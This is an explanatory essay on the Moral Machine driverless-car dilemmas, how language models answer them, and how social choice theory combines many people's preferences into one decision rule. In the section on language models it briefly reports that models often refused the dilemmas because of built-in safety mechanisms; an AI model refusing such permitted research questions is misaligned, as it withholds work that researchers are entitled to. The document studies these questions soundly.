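Awad and colleagues' best evidence came from data they had not published before. After the 13 dilemmas, users could set a slider for each factor, such as one with a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common setting for sex, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and whether to swerve. Most settings clearly favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, younger people over older, and people crossing legally. Status was the exception, because people had favoured executives in the dilemmas but set the slider to equality. Awad and colleagues read this as an implicit bias that users would not want a car to act on.

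The sliders also have a weakness, because each one started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices. The results hardly changed when the researchers counted only people who had moved the slider in question. But these were still the same self-selected players, who had just made 13 forced choices.

Across the methods, people agree that a car should save more people when it can, and that sex and fitness should count for little or nothing. Their answers on age differ by method, so a carmaker could cite the sliders to justify favouring children, or Bigman and Gray to justify ignoring age. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected distinctions by personal features, including age.

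The choice of dilemmas also affected how the factors ranked. In the published analysis, women always faced men and the old always faced the young. The team later added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues expected that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species, since a choice between two groups of women can't show a preference for either sex. They expected the effects of swerving, crossing legally and being a passenger to grow. So the ranking partly reflects how often the two sides of a dilemma differed on each factor.

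### Certain deaths and small risks

The dilemmas specify that the person ahead is a doctor and that she will die. A real car's sensors detect a blurry shape, its software guesses what the shape is, and several manoeuvres are possible, each with uncertain results. Awad and colleagues called their own assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), they defended the simplicity as a strength, because a realistic crash has so many details that people's answers would apply only to that crash.

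They also answered the complaint that such crashes almost never happen. One reply was that even a single case could greatly damage public trust. A better reply was that cars constantly face a milder form of the same trade-off. A car driving between a truck and a cyclist has to divide the room between them, and moving over slightly shifts risk from one person to another. Over millions of miles, these small shifts in risk result in deaths.

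Suppose that ordinary cars kill 100 people, of whom 80 are passengers and 20 are cyclists. Two driving programs would each cut the total to 20:

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

The preference for saving more lives doesn't help us choose between A and B. The weak preference for pedestrians over passengers might favour A, but the people who expressed it were thinking about a zebra crossing where someone was certain to die. They had no chance to say whether it matters that cyclists gain almost nothing from Program B while passengers become much safer. Awad and colleagues conceded that answers to the simple dilemmas don't solve this problem and called them a starting point for experiments on it.

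Other critics object that what people say in a survey poorly predicts what they would do at the wheel, and that a driving simulator would measure their preferences better. Awad and colleagues replied that a car can follow the decisions people reach calmly, and that they did not want to copy a frightened driver's reflexes. This is a good answer if the aim is to record judgements, but it assumes that people clicking through a viral game were reflecting calmly.

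The researchers wrote that the responses were not sufficient on their own to decide how cars should behave. They left regulation to policy experts, but thought those experts should know what the public wants even when they overrule it. Other researchers have since used the data to build automatic decision rules.

### Language models given the same dilemmas

Language models can answer the Moral Machine's questions even though nobody polled the public to teach them how to make such choices. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the pictures into text and posed up to 50,000 dilemmas to each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Most of the models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do, but often more strongly.

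PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving the smaller group. When Takemoto asked for reasons, its answers often stated that fewer people would die, even when more would. Its answers gave the same reason for saving the less fit of two groups of equal size. The model evidently reproduced a respectable moral reason from its training text without relating it to the facts of the case.

Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. The versions of GPT-4 came closest to people overall, and their effects show how the two compare:

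| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit over less fit people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

In the first five rows, GPT-4's preferences have the same direction as people's but are stronger. In the last row, GPT-4 slightly favoured the less fit. Other models reversed more of people's preferences. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus favoured passengers over pedestrians, less fit people over athletes, and people of low status over those of high status.

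The table compares a single program with the average of many people, so it doesn't show that the models are moral extremists. A person who always saves the larger group has an effect of 1 for numbers, higher than GPT-4's, and the human average is lower partly because people disagree with each other. The models' larger effects would still matter on the road, since every car with the same software would make the same choice. An effect of 0.1 for sex gives men and women nearly equal chances, while 0.4 means that the car saves the women in 70 per cent of cases.

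*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 460 dilemmas in 107 languages. It recorded how often each model made the more usual human choice on each of six factors, then measured the distance between the model's six figures and people's. Zero is a perfect match and the maximum is about 2.45. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama family, scored below 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of about 24 percentage points on each factor. GPT-4o Mini came last because it treated most factors as all or nothing. This may be partly because the researchers set every model to give its single most likely answer, so a model that only slightly favours one option picks it every time.

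The answers also changed with the language. Llama 3.1 70B, the best match overall, always put humans before animals in most languages but gave animals more weight in some, including Georgian and Filipino. The distance between its answers and people's was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. The match was no better in widely spoken languages than in those with fewer speakers. Some of the variation may be due to Google Translate, which the researchers used for all the translations, but a Georgian-speaking driver would get different answers whatever the cause.

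Bigger models come closer to people, though slowly. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations and found that the distance *D* from people's nine effects shrinks with the model's size *S* roughly as

D ∝ S^−0.10.

A model ten times as large is therefore about 21 per cent closer, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the small ones. Size explained only about half of the variation, and Takemoto relied on outside estimates of the size of commercial models. Newer models were no closer after accounting for size and reasoning, but nearly all the models came out within two years of each other. A smaller distance means only closer agreement with the Moral Machine's volunteers, who were mostly Western.

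*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five leading models on the simplest case, the classic trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five workers to one. All five answered that pulling the lever is permissible and labelled their reasoning utilitarian, meaning that it aims at the best total outcome.

Forcing a choice between two options distorts the models' answers much as it does people's. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), models faced a range of moral dilemmas with a compromise and a reframed alternative added to the two original options. Their choices changed substantially, and the commercial models generally preferred the compromise to the reframing. A test with only the original options would have recorded firm preferences for options that the models drop when they have a better one.

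The matches on pets and numbers suggest that a model can learn widely shared values from ordinary text without any survey, though that text may include the survey's own findings. Takemoto points out that companies mostly keep their training data secret, but argues that the models are unlikely to have been trained on the 10,000 generated dilemmas word for word. They could still have learned people's preferences from news reports that summarise the experiment. However, GPT-4o's effect for age was only 0.2, compared with about 0.5 for people. A model that simply repeated the famous findings should have come closer on age, which is one of the best known.

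The models' answers also don't come from training text alone. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused the dilemmas because of built-in safety mechanisms, and warns that commercial models such as GPT-4o have already been through safety training. That training could explain why several models protect the less fit or the poor where people do the opposite. Ahmad and Takemoto suggest instead that the models exaggerate protective principles found in their training text. The published tests can't separate the two explanations.

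A company can change a model's answers without meaning to. In crashes where a car could save either pedestrians or its passengers, early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash would have saved the pedestrians about 15 per cent of the time (an effect of −0.7), and a later version would have done so about 85 per cent of the time (+0.7).

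## Turning many people's answers into one decision rule

If a car whose brakes have failed is to act on public opinion, its makers need to give it a rule in advance, because there is no time for a vote. The rule has to cover new cases, since the exact crash has probably never appeared in a survey. Noothigattu and colleagues built such a rule from an earlier batch of Moral Machine data, with 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people. They intended it only as a last resort, for when the car had no technical way to avoid the harm and the law didn't cover the situation.

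### From answers to weights

Their method has four steps:

1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a set of weights to each person's answers.
3. Average everyone's weights.
4. When a dilemma arises, choose the option that scores highest on the average weights.

The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers: one for whether the people are passengers or pedestrians, one for whether they are crossing legally, 20 for how many there are of each character type (such as male athletes, pregnant women and dogs), and one for the total. If *x* is this list of numbers and *β* is a voter's list of weights, the voter's score for the outcome is *β·x*, the sum of each number multiplied by its weight.

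People don't always answer consistently, so the model adds some random noise to each score. The chance that a voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is then

P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z)),

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. Statisticians call this a probit model. A lead of one point gives about 84 per cent, and a lead of two gives about 98.

To find a voter's weights, a computer looks for the *β* that makes that person's actual answers most probable. If the voter chose *X*ⱼ over *Z*ⱼ in comparison *j*, it maximises

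Σⱼ log Φ(β·(Xⱼ − Zⱼ)).

This is maximum likelihood estimation. Any peak the computer finds in the sum is the highest one, so fitting weights for more than a million people is practical.

Averaging the weights makes the decision faster. A car can't process a million sets of weights in a split second, but it can store one average set, use it to score each option and choose the option with the highest score.

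Noothigattu and colleagues proved a theorem that connects this procedure to voting. It assumes a large population of voters who all have the average weights and differ only through random noise. The option with the highest average score then wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in a voter's ranking. Most familiar rules qualify, including plurality, where the option with the most first places wins, and the Borda count, where an option gets a point each time a voter ranks another option below it.

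The proof compares rankings in pairs. If option *a* has a higher score than option *b*, any ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. A rule with those three properties therefore can't elect *b* and reject *a*.

This is convenient, because voting rules often produce different results for real electorates, and even a single rule can change its winner when the list of options changes. Suppose one voter ranks five options x, u, v, y, w and another ranks them y, w, x, u, v. Under the Borda count, x wins with 6 points to y's 5. If the losing options u and v are removed, y beats x by 3 points to 2. Noothigattu and colleagues showed that this can't happen to the Borda count in their imaginary population.

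But the theorem only covers that population. Real voters have different weights, and the third step replaces them with people who all want the same thing and disagree only by chance. It's not so surprising that the voting rules agree for voters like these.

### Three voters

To see what averaging does, suppose a car can save either three passengers or four pedestrians, and all that matters is how many people it saves and how many of them are pedestrians. We can then write the options as (3, 0) and (4, 4).

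| Voter | Weights | Three passengers | Four pedestrians | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | 3 | 4 | Pedestrians |
| Ben | (1, 1) | 3 | 8 | Pedestrians |
| Cal | (0.5, −1) | 1.5 | −2 | Passengers |
| Average | (0.83, 0) | 2.5 | 3.3 | Pedestrians |

Ana cares only about the number of lives. Ben gives pedestrians extra weight and Cal gives them less weight by the same amount, so on average pedestrians get no special treatment. The car will therefore ignore who is on foot, even though two of the three voters think it matters.

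If Cal's weights are doubled to (1, −2), Cal still ranks every pair of outcomes in the same order. The only change is that the model predicts more consistent answers from Cal in close cases. But the average becomes (1, −0.33), which gives the passengers 3 points and the pedestrians about 2.7. The car now saves the passengers, although two of the three voters still prefer to save the pedestrians.

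Unlike a majority vote, an average of weights gives more influence to people with larger weights, and the model assigns larger weights to people who answer more predictably. That may be reasonable if consistency reflects strength of feeling. But it may also give more influence to someone who follows a crude rule, such as always saving the passengers, than to someone who thinks about each case.

### What 98.2 per cent measures

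Noothigattu and colleagues tested the average weights on 3,000 dilemmas. The choices matched those of a full vote in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of dilemmas with ten.

The researchers simulated the "full vote" by repeatedly picking a voter at random, using that person's fitted weights to generate a ranking, and applying the Borda count to the resulting rankings. The test shows that averaging a million fitted models loses little compared with combining their separate rankings. It doesn't show whether the models resemble the voters, whether the voters represent the public, or whether the choices are right.

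The resemblance is open to doubt because the average user made about 14 comparisons, and many very different sets of 23 weights can fit 14 answers perfectly. The researchers tested the fitting step on invented voters whose true weights they knew. With 10 weights per voter and 30 comparisons each, the group's choice from the fitted weights matched its choice from the true weights 84.3 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 92.4 per cent with 100 comparisons each, and fell to 74.6 per cent with 20 weights and 30 comparisons. They couldn't run this test on the Moral Machine data because nobody knows the users' true weights.

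They expected much of the noise to cancel out in the average. They also cite later work in which assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution improved predictions of individual answers. Averaging helps with random errors, but it won't correct a mistake that most users share.

### Kidneys and food donations

In kidney exchange, the public's answers decide much less. Some patients have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but isn't a match. An exchange finds sets of these patient-donor pairs in which the donors can give to each other's patients, and software searches for the plan that treats the most people. Often several plans tie for the most patients treated.

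In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public judgements to choose among those tied plans. As Noothigattu and colleagues describe the work, 289 people on Mechanical Turk compared eight simplified types of patient. The researchers turned the answers into a weight for each type, and the software picked the tied plan with the highest total weight. Because the answers only break ties, they cannot reduce the number of transplants.

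Noothigattu and colleagues object to the way this method uses the weights, which show how often people prefer one patient to another but not by how much. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, the young patient's weight is nine times as large, but that doesn't make the young patient's transplant nine times as valuable to society. Suppose one plan treats patients with weights of 9 and 1, and another treats two patients with weights of 4 each. The first plan wins by 10 to 8. If the transplant for the patient with weight 9 is really worth 6 on that scale, the second plan should have won by 8 to 7.

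A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), lets preferences vary from person to person, using a model that economists developed to study car prices. Neither approach accounts for the voters being people doing small paid tasks online rather than patients waiting for a kidney.

For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that has to decide which of several hundred organisations gets each food donation. The nearest food pantry is the most efficient choice, but a more distant one may need the food more.

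The voters were a few dozen donors, volunteer drivers, members of the charity's staff and representatives of the organisations that receive the food. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models fitted to their answers correctly predicted about 90 per cent of their choices. When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients and the Borda count combines the rankings.

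According to *WeBuildAI*, participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, and taking part made the process fairer. This is much better evidence that a model represents its voter than anything in the driverless-car study. Allocating donations also leaves more room for delay and error than driving does. A delivery can wait while a few dozen models vote, so there is no need to average their weights, and the charity can make up for a poor decision with the next donation. However, the people who eat the food had a vote only through the organisations that serve them.

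### How minorities fare

Averaging causes more trouble when voters fall into groups with conflicting values. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied the simplest case, with one majority and one minority, where everyone within a group has the same weights.

Draw each group's weights as an arrow, and make all the arrows the same length so that neither group counts for more by being more consistent. If two arrows point the same way, the groups agree about everything, and if they point in opposite directions, they disagree about everything. In between, the share of decisions on which they disagree is

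angle between the arrows ÷ 180°.

A group prefers *x* to *z* whenever the arrow for *x − z* lies within 90 degrees of the group's own arrow. If two groups' arrows are *θ* degrees apart, the differences that please only one group fill two wedges of *θ* degrees each, out of a full circle of 360, so the groups disagree on a fraction *θ*/180 of comparisons. This assumes that differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, which may not be true of real traffic.

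The average arrow lies between the two groups' arrows. Whenever the average disagrees with the majority, it must agree with the minority, so the minority's share of disputed decisions is

angle between average and majority ÷ angle between minority and majority.

Suppose the minority is 30 per cent of the population and its arrow is at 90 degrees to the majority's. Let the majority's weights be (1, 0) and the minority's (0, 1). The average is

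0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3).

The angle between this average and the majority's arrow has a tangent of 0.3/0.7, so it is 23.2 degrees. The minority therefore wins 23.2/90, or about 26 per cent, of the disputes.

At 150 degrees the minority's weights are (−0.87, 0.5), and the average is (0.44, 0.15). That average is only 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 18.8/150, or about 12.5 per cent. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

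| Angle between the groups | Share of all decisions in dispute | Disputes won by a 30 per cent minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

A minority that mostly agrees with everyone else wins nearly its proportional share of disputes. As its values move further from the majority's, it has more disputes and wins a smaller share of them.

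"Tyranny of the majority" is a harsh name for averaging, which gives the minority less say than its share of the population but more than a simple majority vote would. If everyone in each group voted alike, 70 per cent would beat 30 per cent in every majority vote.

With two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, so the 98.2 per cent figure means the outvoted side got its way in at most 1.8 per cent of the tests. Noothigattu and colleagues counted those cases as errors, but in some of them averaging may have let the minority win.

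### Strategic answers

So far everyone has answered honestly. If the groups know how the system works, they can do better by exaggerating.

In the 90-degree example, the majority cares about the first number and is indifferent to the second, which might be whether the people saved are pedestrians. The minority cares only about pedestrians. If the majority pretends to be against pedestrians and reports (0.90, −0.43), the average becomes

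0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0).

This points in exactly the direction the majority wanted, and the minority's share of disputes falls from 26 per cent to zero. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always find a report that does this, whatever the minority reports.

A 30 per cent minority can exaggerate too, but it can move the average by at most 25.4 degrees from whatever the majority reports. If the groups' true arrows are less than 154.6 degrees apart, there is a stable outcome in which neither group can gain by changing its answers, and the majority wins every dispute. If they are further apart, at least one group can always gain by changing its answers.

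Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group don't need to conspire, as long as each knows the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. A visitor to the Moral Machine seems unlikely to do this, since one person among 1.3 million has almost no effect and the game had no consequences. A lobby group would be a more plausible threat if it knew the answers would be used in real cars.

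Besides giving false answers, people could change a society's overall values so that machines following them will change too. Seth Baum (2024) examines ways to do this in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. At the extreme, Baum writes, someone could alter who makes up the society, through fertility policy or even genocide. His response combines ethics, to distinguish good influences from bad ones, with governance to act on the distinction. The distinction is needed because persuading people to care more about cyclists would also change the average, and few people would call that an attack.

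### Other ways to combine the answers

An alternative is to take the median of each weight separately. A person can't shift the median by exaggerating, because moving from slightly above it to far above it doesn't change it. Feffer and colleagues found this method stable in their two-group case, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone answers honestly. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's weights, and people can sometimes shift it in their favor by answering strategically.

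Another option, which theorists call random dictatorship, is to pick one person at random and follow that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, since anyone's answers might be the ones used, and a 30 per cent minority can expect to win 30 per cent of disputes. But the decision ignores the views of everyone except the person drawn. Drawing once for a whole fleet of cars could let an eccentric set the rule for everybody, while drawing before each crash could make two identical crashes end differently.

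A less drastic method divides the wins among voters over a long series of decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) used Moral Machine data to test voting rules designed to do this, with one fitted model per country acting as a voter. The paper describes the test as a small experiment and a starting point for further research.

Sharing the wins seems fair for food donations, where a pantry that missed out this week can go first next week, but much less fair for crashes. If a car hit a pedestrian because people who favour pedestrians had won last time, she would have good reason to complain.

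### The limits of any voting rule

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences, offers many more rules, but all of them have drawbacks. Suppose three people rank what a delivery robot should do when it meets a crowd:

- Dee prefers waiting, then going round, then pushing through.
- Eli prefers going round, then pushing through, then waiting.
- Fay prefers pushing through, then waiting, then going round.

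Two of the three people prefer waiting to going round, two prefer going round to pushing through, and two prefer pushing through to waiting. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each person's preferences are consistent.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is general. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

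- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

The Borda count fails the second condition, which is why removing two losing options changed the winner in the example with five options.

Averaging weights avoids the circle because it gives every option a single score, and options ranked by score can't form a circle. It can do this because it uses how strongly people seem to prefer the options as well as how they rank them. The drawback is that it has to compare one person's strength of preference with another's, and in the example with Cal, that comparison decided who lived.

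The economist Amartya Sen thought that some decisions should belong to individuals, and Kevin Baum and Slavkovik apply his idea to machines. If someone considers nudity wrong and wants their phone to block it, the views of millions of other users seem irrelevant.

Sen showed that even this modest principle can conflict with unanimity. In his example, adapted here to include a household robot, the robot can read a racy novel to Pru, to Lou or to nobody. Pru would most like nobody to hear it, but would rather listen herself than let it corrupt Lou. Lou would most like Pru to hear it, because he thinks it would do her good, but would rather listen himself than waste the book.

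If each person decides what the robot reads to them, "nobody" beats "Pru", and "Lou" beats "nobody". But both people prefer "Pru" to "Lou". Respecting both their individual choices and their unanimous preference again produces a cycle, even with only two people.

### The case for social choice theory

Combining people's views may still be a good idea. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2017 that a combination of many people's moral views might be better than any one person's, because individual mistakes would cancel out. Noothigattu and colleagues quote this passage.

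If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of giving the right answer, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a shared prejudice cuts each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. The Moral Machine players' bias towards executives disappeared when they had sliders, so it was a shared mistake by their own later standard.

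In a 2024 position paper, Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers who train AI on many people's feedback already combine preferences, often without noticing, and could learn from social choice theory, which has long studied the problem. As Baum and Slavkovik describe it, the paper recommends checking that a method resists strategic answers, that near-copies of an option don't affect the result, and that the result doesn't depend on who gave which answer.

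Baum and Slavkovik largely accept the first two checks but doubt the third, because whether to treat all voters alike is itself a moral question. A group choosing lunch might let the person whose birthday it is order first, and in a hospital a doctor's judgement may deserve extra weight.

### Three choices for the designers

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single overall ethical view for a machine to discover, so designers must create one. To do so, they must decide on standing (whose views count), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them) before the system can start.

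Noothigattu and colleagues gave standing to anyone who played an online game, Freedman and colleagues to paid online workers, and Lee and colleagues to people involved with the charity. All three measured views by asking people to choose between two options, which records what they choose but not why. To combine those views, the first system averaged weights, the second broke ties and the third used a Borda count. Other reasonable decisions about whom to include and how to measure and combine their views could have produced a different "view of society" from the same population.

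Baum and Slavkovik go further, arguing that voting only moves the moral commitments elsewhere, often hiding them. They add that someone must still weigh different values against each other, such as privacy against historical truth, and decide what to do when it is unclear which facts or moral principles apply.

*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023), for example, measured how closely the choices of 51,122 people who had answered all 13 Moral Machine dilemmas each followed six ethical principles, such as saving the most human lives or protecting people who cross legally. It then gave each principle seats in an imaginary parliament of 100 delegates, in proportion to the principle's support, and had the delegates vote on dilemmas.

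One principle was to save the most years of human life. The data only recorded whether someone was a child, an adult or elderly, so the researchers assumed ages of 10, 35 and 60 and a lifespan of 85. A child therefore has 75 years left and an elderly person 25, so saving one child counts as much as saving three elderly people, a ratio that no voter chose. If the researchers had assumed that elderly people were 70, saving one child would have counted as much as saving five of them. The researchers concluded that the outcome depended heavily on how they had formulated the principles, and advised caution about using such a system.

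Baum and Slavkovik are right that the moral choices don't go away, but a voting procedure needn't hide them. Noothigattu and colleagues published each step of their procedure, so Feffer and colleagues could work out how it affects a minority. Someone who objects to the 26 per cent can propose another rule and calculate its effects, which is harder to do with an engineer's private judgement.

### Language models and the present state of research

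The largest systems that combine people's preferences today are probably language models. Developers fit a preference model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to give answers that the preference model scores highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews what this procedure does when people disagree.

If there is plenty of data and every answer can have its own score, the standard method ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, with answers ranking higher the more often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. If developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, as many do, they get the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Most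 developers probably don't think of either decision as choosing a voting system.

The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. Then someone adds a copy of B with a typing error. Everyone ranks the copy just below B, and 60 per cent still prefer A to either version. A beats the other answers 60 per cent of the time on average. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and the copy 100 per cent of the time, which averages 70 per cent, so adding the copy makes B win.

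This is a practical problem because language models produce many near-identical answers. Researchers have found a correction that gives less weight to answers that have many near-copies, but somebody has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

Real preference models calculate scores from an answer's features, so they can't score each answer independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, as a result, a model with one set of weights fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons can rank answer B above answer A even when every person prefers A. Noothigattu and colleagues' method avoids this by averaging the voters' individual weights. If an option scores higher than another on every voter's weights, it also scores higher on the average.

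Pooled comparisons also hide how much people care. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers can produce the same results as one that is bitterly divided. Under some assumptions, just two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart.

Other proposals do not pick a single best answer. A maximal lottery chooses among answers at random, with probabilities set so that people would not, on average, prefer any other answer or mixture of answers. In the example of the robot and the crowd, waiting, going round and pushing through would each have a one-in-three chance. Some developers instead train several models for groups with different values, or adjust one model to each user. Personalising avoids many disputes, though Halpern and colleagues note that it can reinforce the views people already hold. It is also little help with a car, because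 the person in front of the car is subject to settings the owner chose.

Strategic answers remain a problem too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews systems that learn from data how to combine preferences, and lists 18 unsolved problems. In auctions, for example, developers train a program to penalise rules that reward lying. If the program's search for profitable lies is too weak, the rule will look safe in training but fail when real bidders search harder.

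Most of this research begins after someone has decided to build the system and collect the answers. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that people should have a say at every stage, from whether to use AI for the task at all, to the choice of data, labels and training goals, to how the system behaves in use. They write that a small number of people currently make most of these decisions centrally.

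They also accept that some groups may deserve more weight than others at different stages, as cyclists might when a firm decides how much room its cars should leave them. They suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers set those weights, though someone would still have to choose its members.

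## Whether people's choices can show what a machine ought to do

Suppose researchers found a perfect way to combine people's answers, so that a driverless car did exactly what the public would choose. Somebody hit by that car could still ask why the public's choice was a good enough reason to hit them. The usual answer is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines that work among people have to act, and some of their actions decide who gets hurt.
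2. No moral theory commands enough agreement to settle how they should act.
3. People's considered choices are the best guide available.
4. So machines should follow people's considered choices.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which combines four claims: that people's choices are evidence of what is right, that pooling many choices cancels out individual mistakes, that people are more willing to accept machines that share their views, and that people are entitled to have their views followed. Someone can believe any one of these claims and reject the rest.

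### Do machines have to make moral choices?

A car whose brakes have failed can't avoid making a choice, since carrying straight on also kills somebody. Slower machines have the same problem. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes a care robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. If the patient refuses, the robot can accept the refusal or tell the doctor, and doing nothing amounts to accepting it.

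Hubert Etienne, a critic of the Moral Machine, thinks that human drivers should keep these decisions. According to a summary of Etienne's paper by Rigley (2022), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, his reason is that a car is not a moral agent, so nobody is clearly responsible for what it decides. But a person can't always take over. The philosopher Travis LaCroix points out in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) that human reactions are too slow for a split-second decision, and a robotaxi may have no driver.

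Etienne also doubts that self-driving cars are worth having, because the money spent on them could feed starving people and the cars would kill some people who would otherwise have lived. Rigley finds this part of the paper less convincing, and both points would also count against airbags.

A better objection starts from the observation in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) that a seat belt prevents injuries without understanding ethics. In the same way, a machine can follow safety rules that people have written for it. So the first premise shows that somebody has to justify what the machine does, but not that the machine needs a general ability to tell right from wrong. The care robot could have a short list of medicines that are dangerous to skip and call a nurse about those.

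### How much do people disagree?

Moral theories sometimes conflict. A utilitarian would pull the lever in the standard trolley problem, killing one person to save five. A utilitarian would also push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path if that were the only way to save the five. A follower of Immanuel Kant would refuse to push, because that uses a person merely as a means. LaCroix and Luccioni, who discuss both cases in a 2025 paper on testing machines for ethics, add that different theories often recommend the same action for different reasons. A utilitarian and a Kantian would agree that a delivery robot shouldn't knock over a man with a walking stick, so we can know that without choosing between their theories.

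Experts can also agree on rules without agreeing on a theory. Germany's commission on automated driving did so when it ruled out distinctions by age and other personal features, but it had more trouble deciding whether the number of victims should count. It wrote that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but it also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. Those guidelines are of little help to an engineer who has to choose between hitting one person and hitting two.

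The second premise is therefore true of theories but only partly true of rules. It leaves room for public opinion on questions like the one about numbers, but much less on whether a car may prefer the young. Asking the public instead of theorists also doesn't remove the disagreement, because members of the public disagree too.

### From "is" to "ought"

The best-known objection to the third premise is that facts about what people choose can't, by themselves, show what anyone ought to do. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) illustrate it with the argument that few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical. The conclusion adds an ethical judgment to a premise that only describes people. Kim and colleagues call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy.

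Adding a premise such as "machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values" would make the argument valid, but that premise is false, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery.

The obvious response is to let the machine learn only from good behaviour. Kim and colleagues compare two machines that learned by imitation. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, learned conversation from Twitter users and began to send racist and misogynistic messages after some users sent it similar ones. A robotic wheelchair learned from pedestrians to keep to the right, and it turned out well because its designers had picked considerate pedestrians. Kim and colleagues suggest that the same method could have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street.

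Selecting the data is a reasonable approach, but then the machine's norms come from its trainers' principles rather than from observation. Kim and colleagues want the trainers to state and defend those principles. Tesla's engineers relied on a principle rather than on observed behavior when they trained a car to obey stop signs that nearly all their drivers rolled through.

They make the same point about the Moral Machine. Suppose people in some country value members of an ethnic minority less than others. A car trained on their answers would have the same bias, unless the survey left ethnicity out. The designers did leave it out, which was itself an ethical choice. The data would then be a poor record of that country's culture, because it would omit a widespread prejudice. It would also be a poor guide to ethics, because nobody has examined the remaining preferences.

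This defeats the idea that a record of choices is enough to justify a machine's behaviour. It doesn't defeat the more modest claim that choices are evidence. A high temperature doesn't logically entail an infection either, but doctors still use thermometers. In the mathematics of evidence, a public verdict that an act is wrong changes the odds like this:

odds after = odds before × P(people condemn it | it is wrong) / P(people condemn it | it is not wrong).

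If people condemn 90 per cent of wrong acts and 30 per cent of harmless ones, learning that they condemn an act triples the odds that it is wrong. It would not change the odds if they condemned both kinds equally often.

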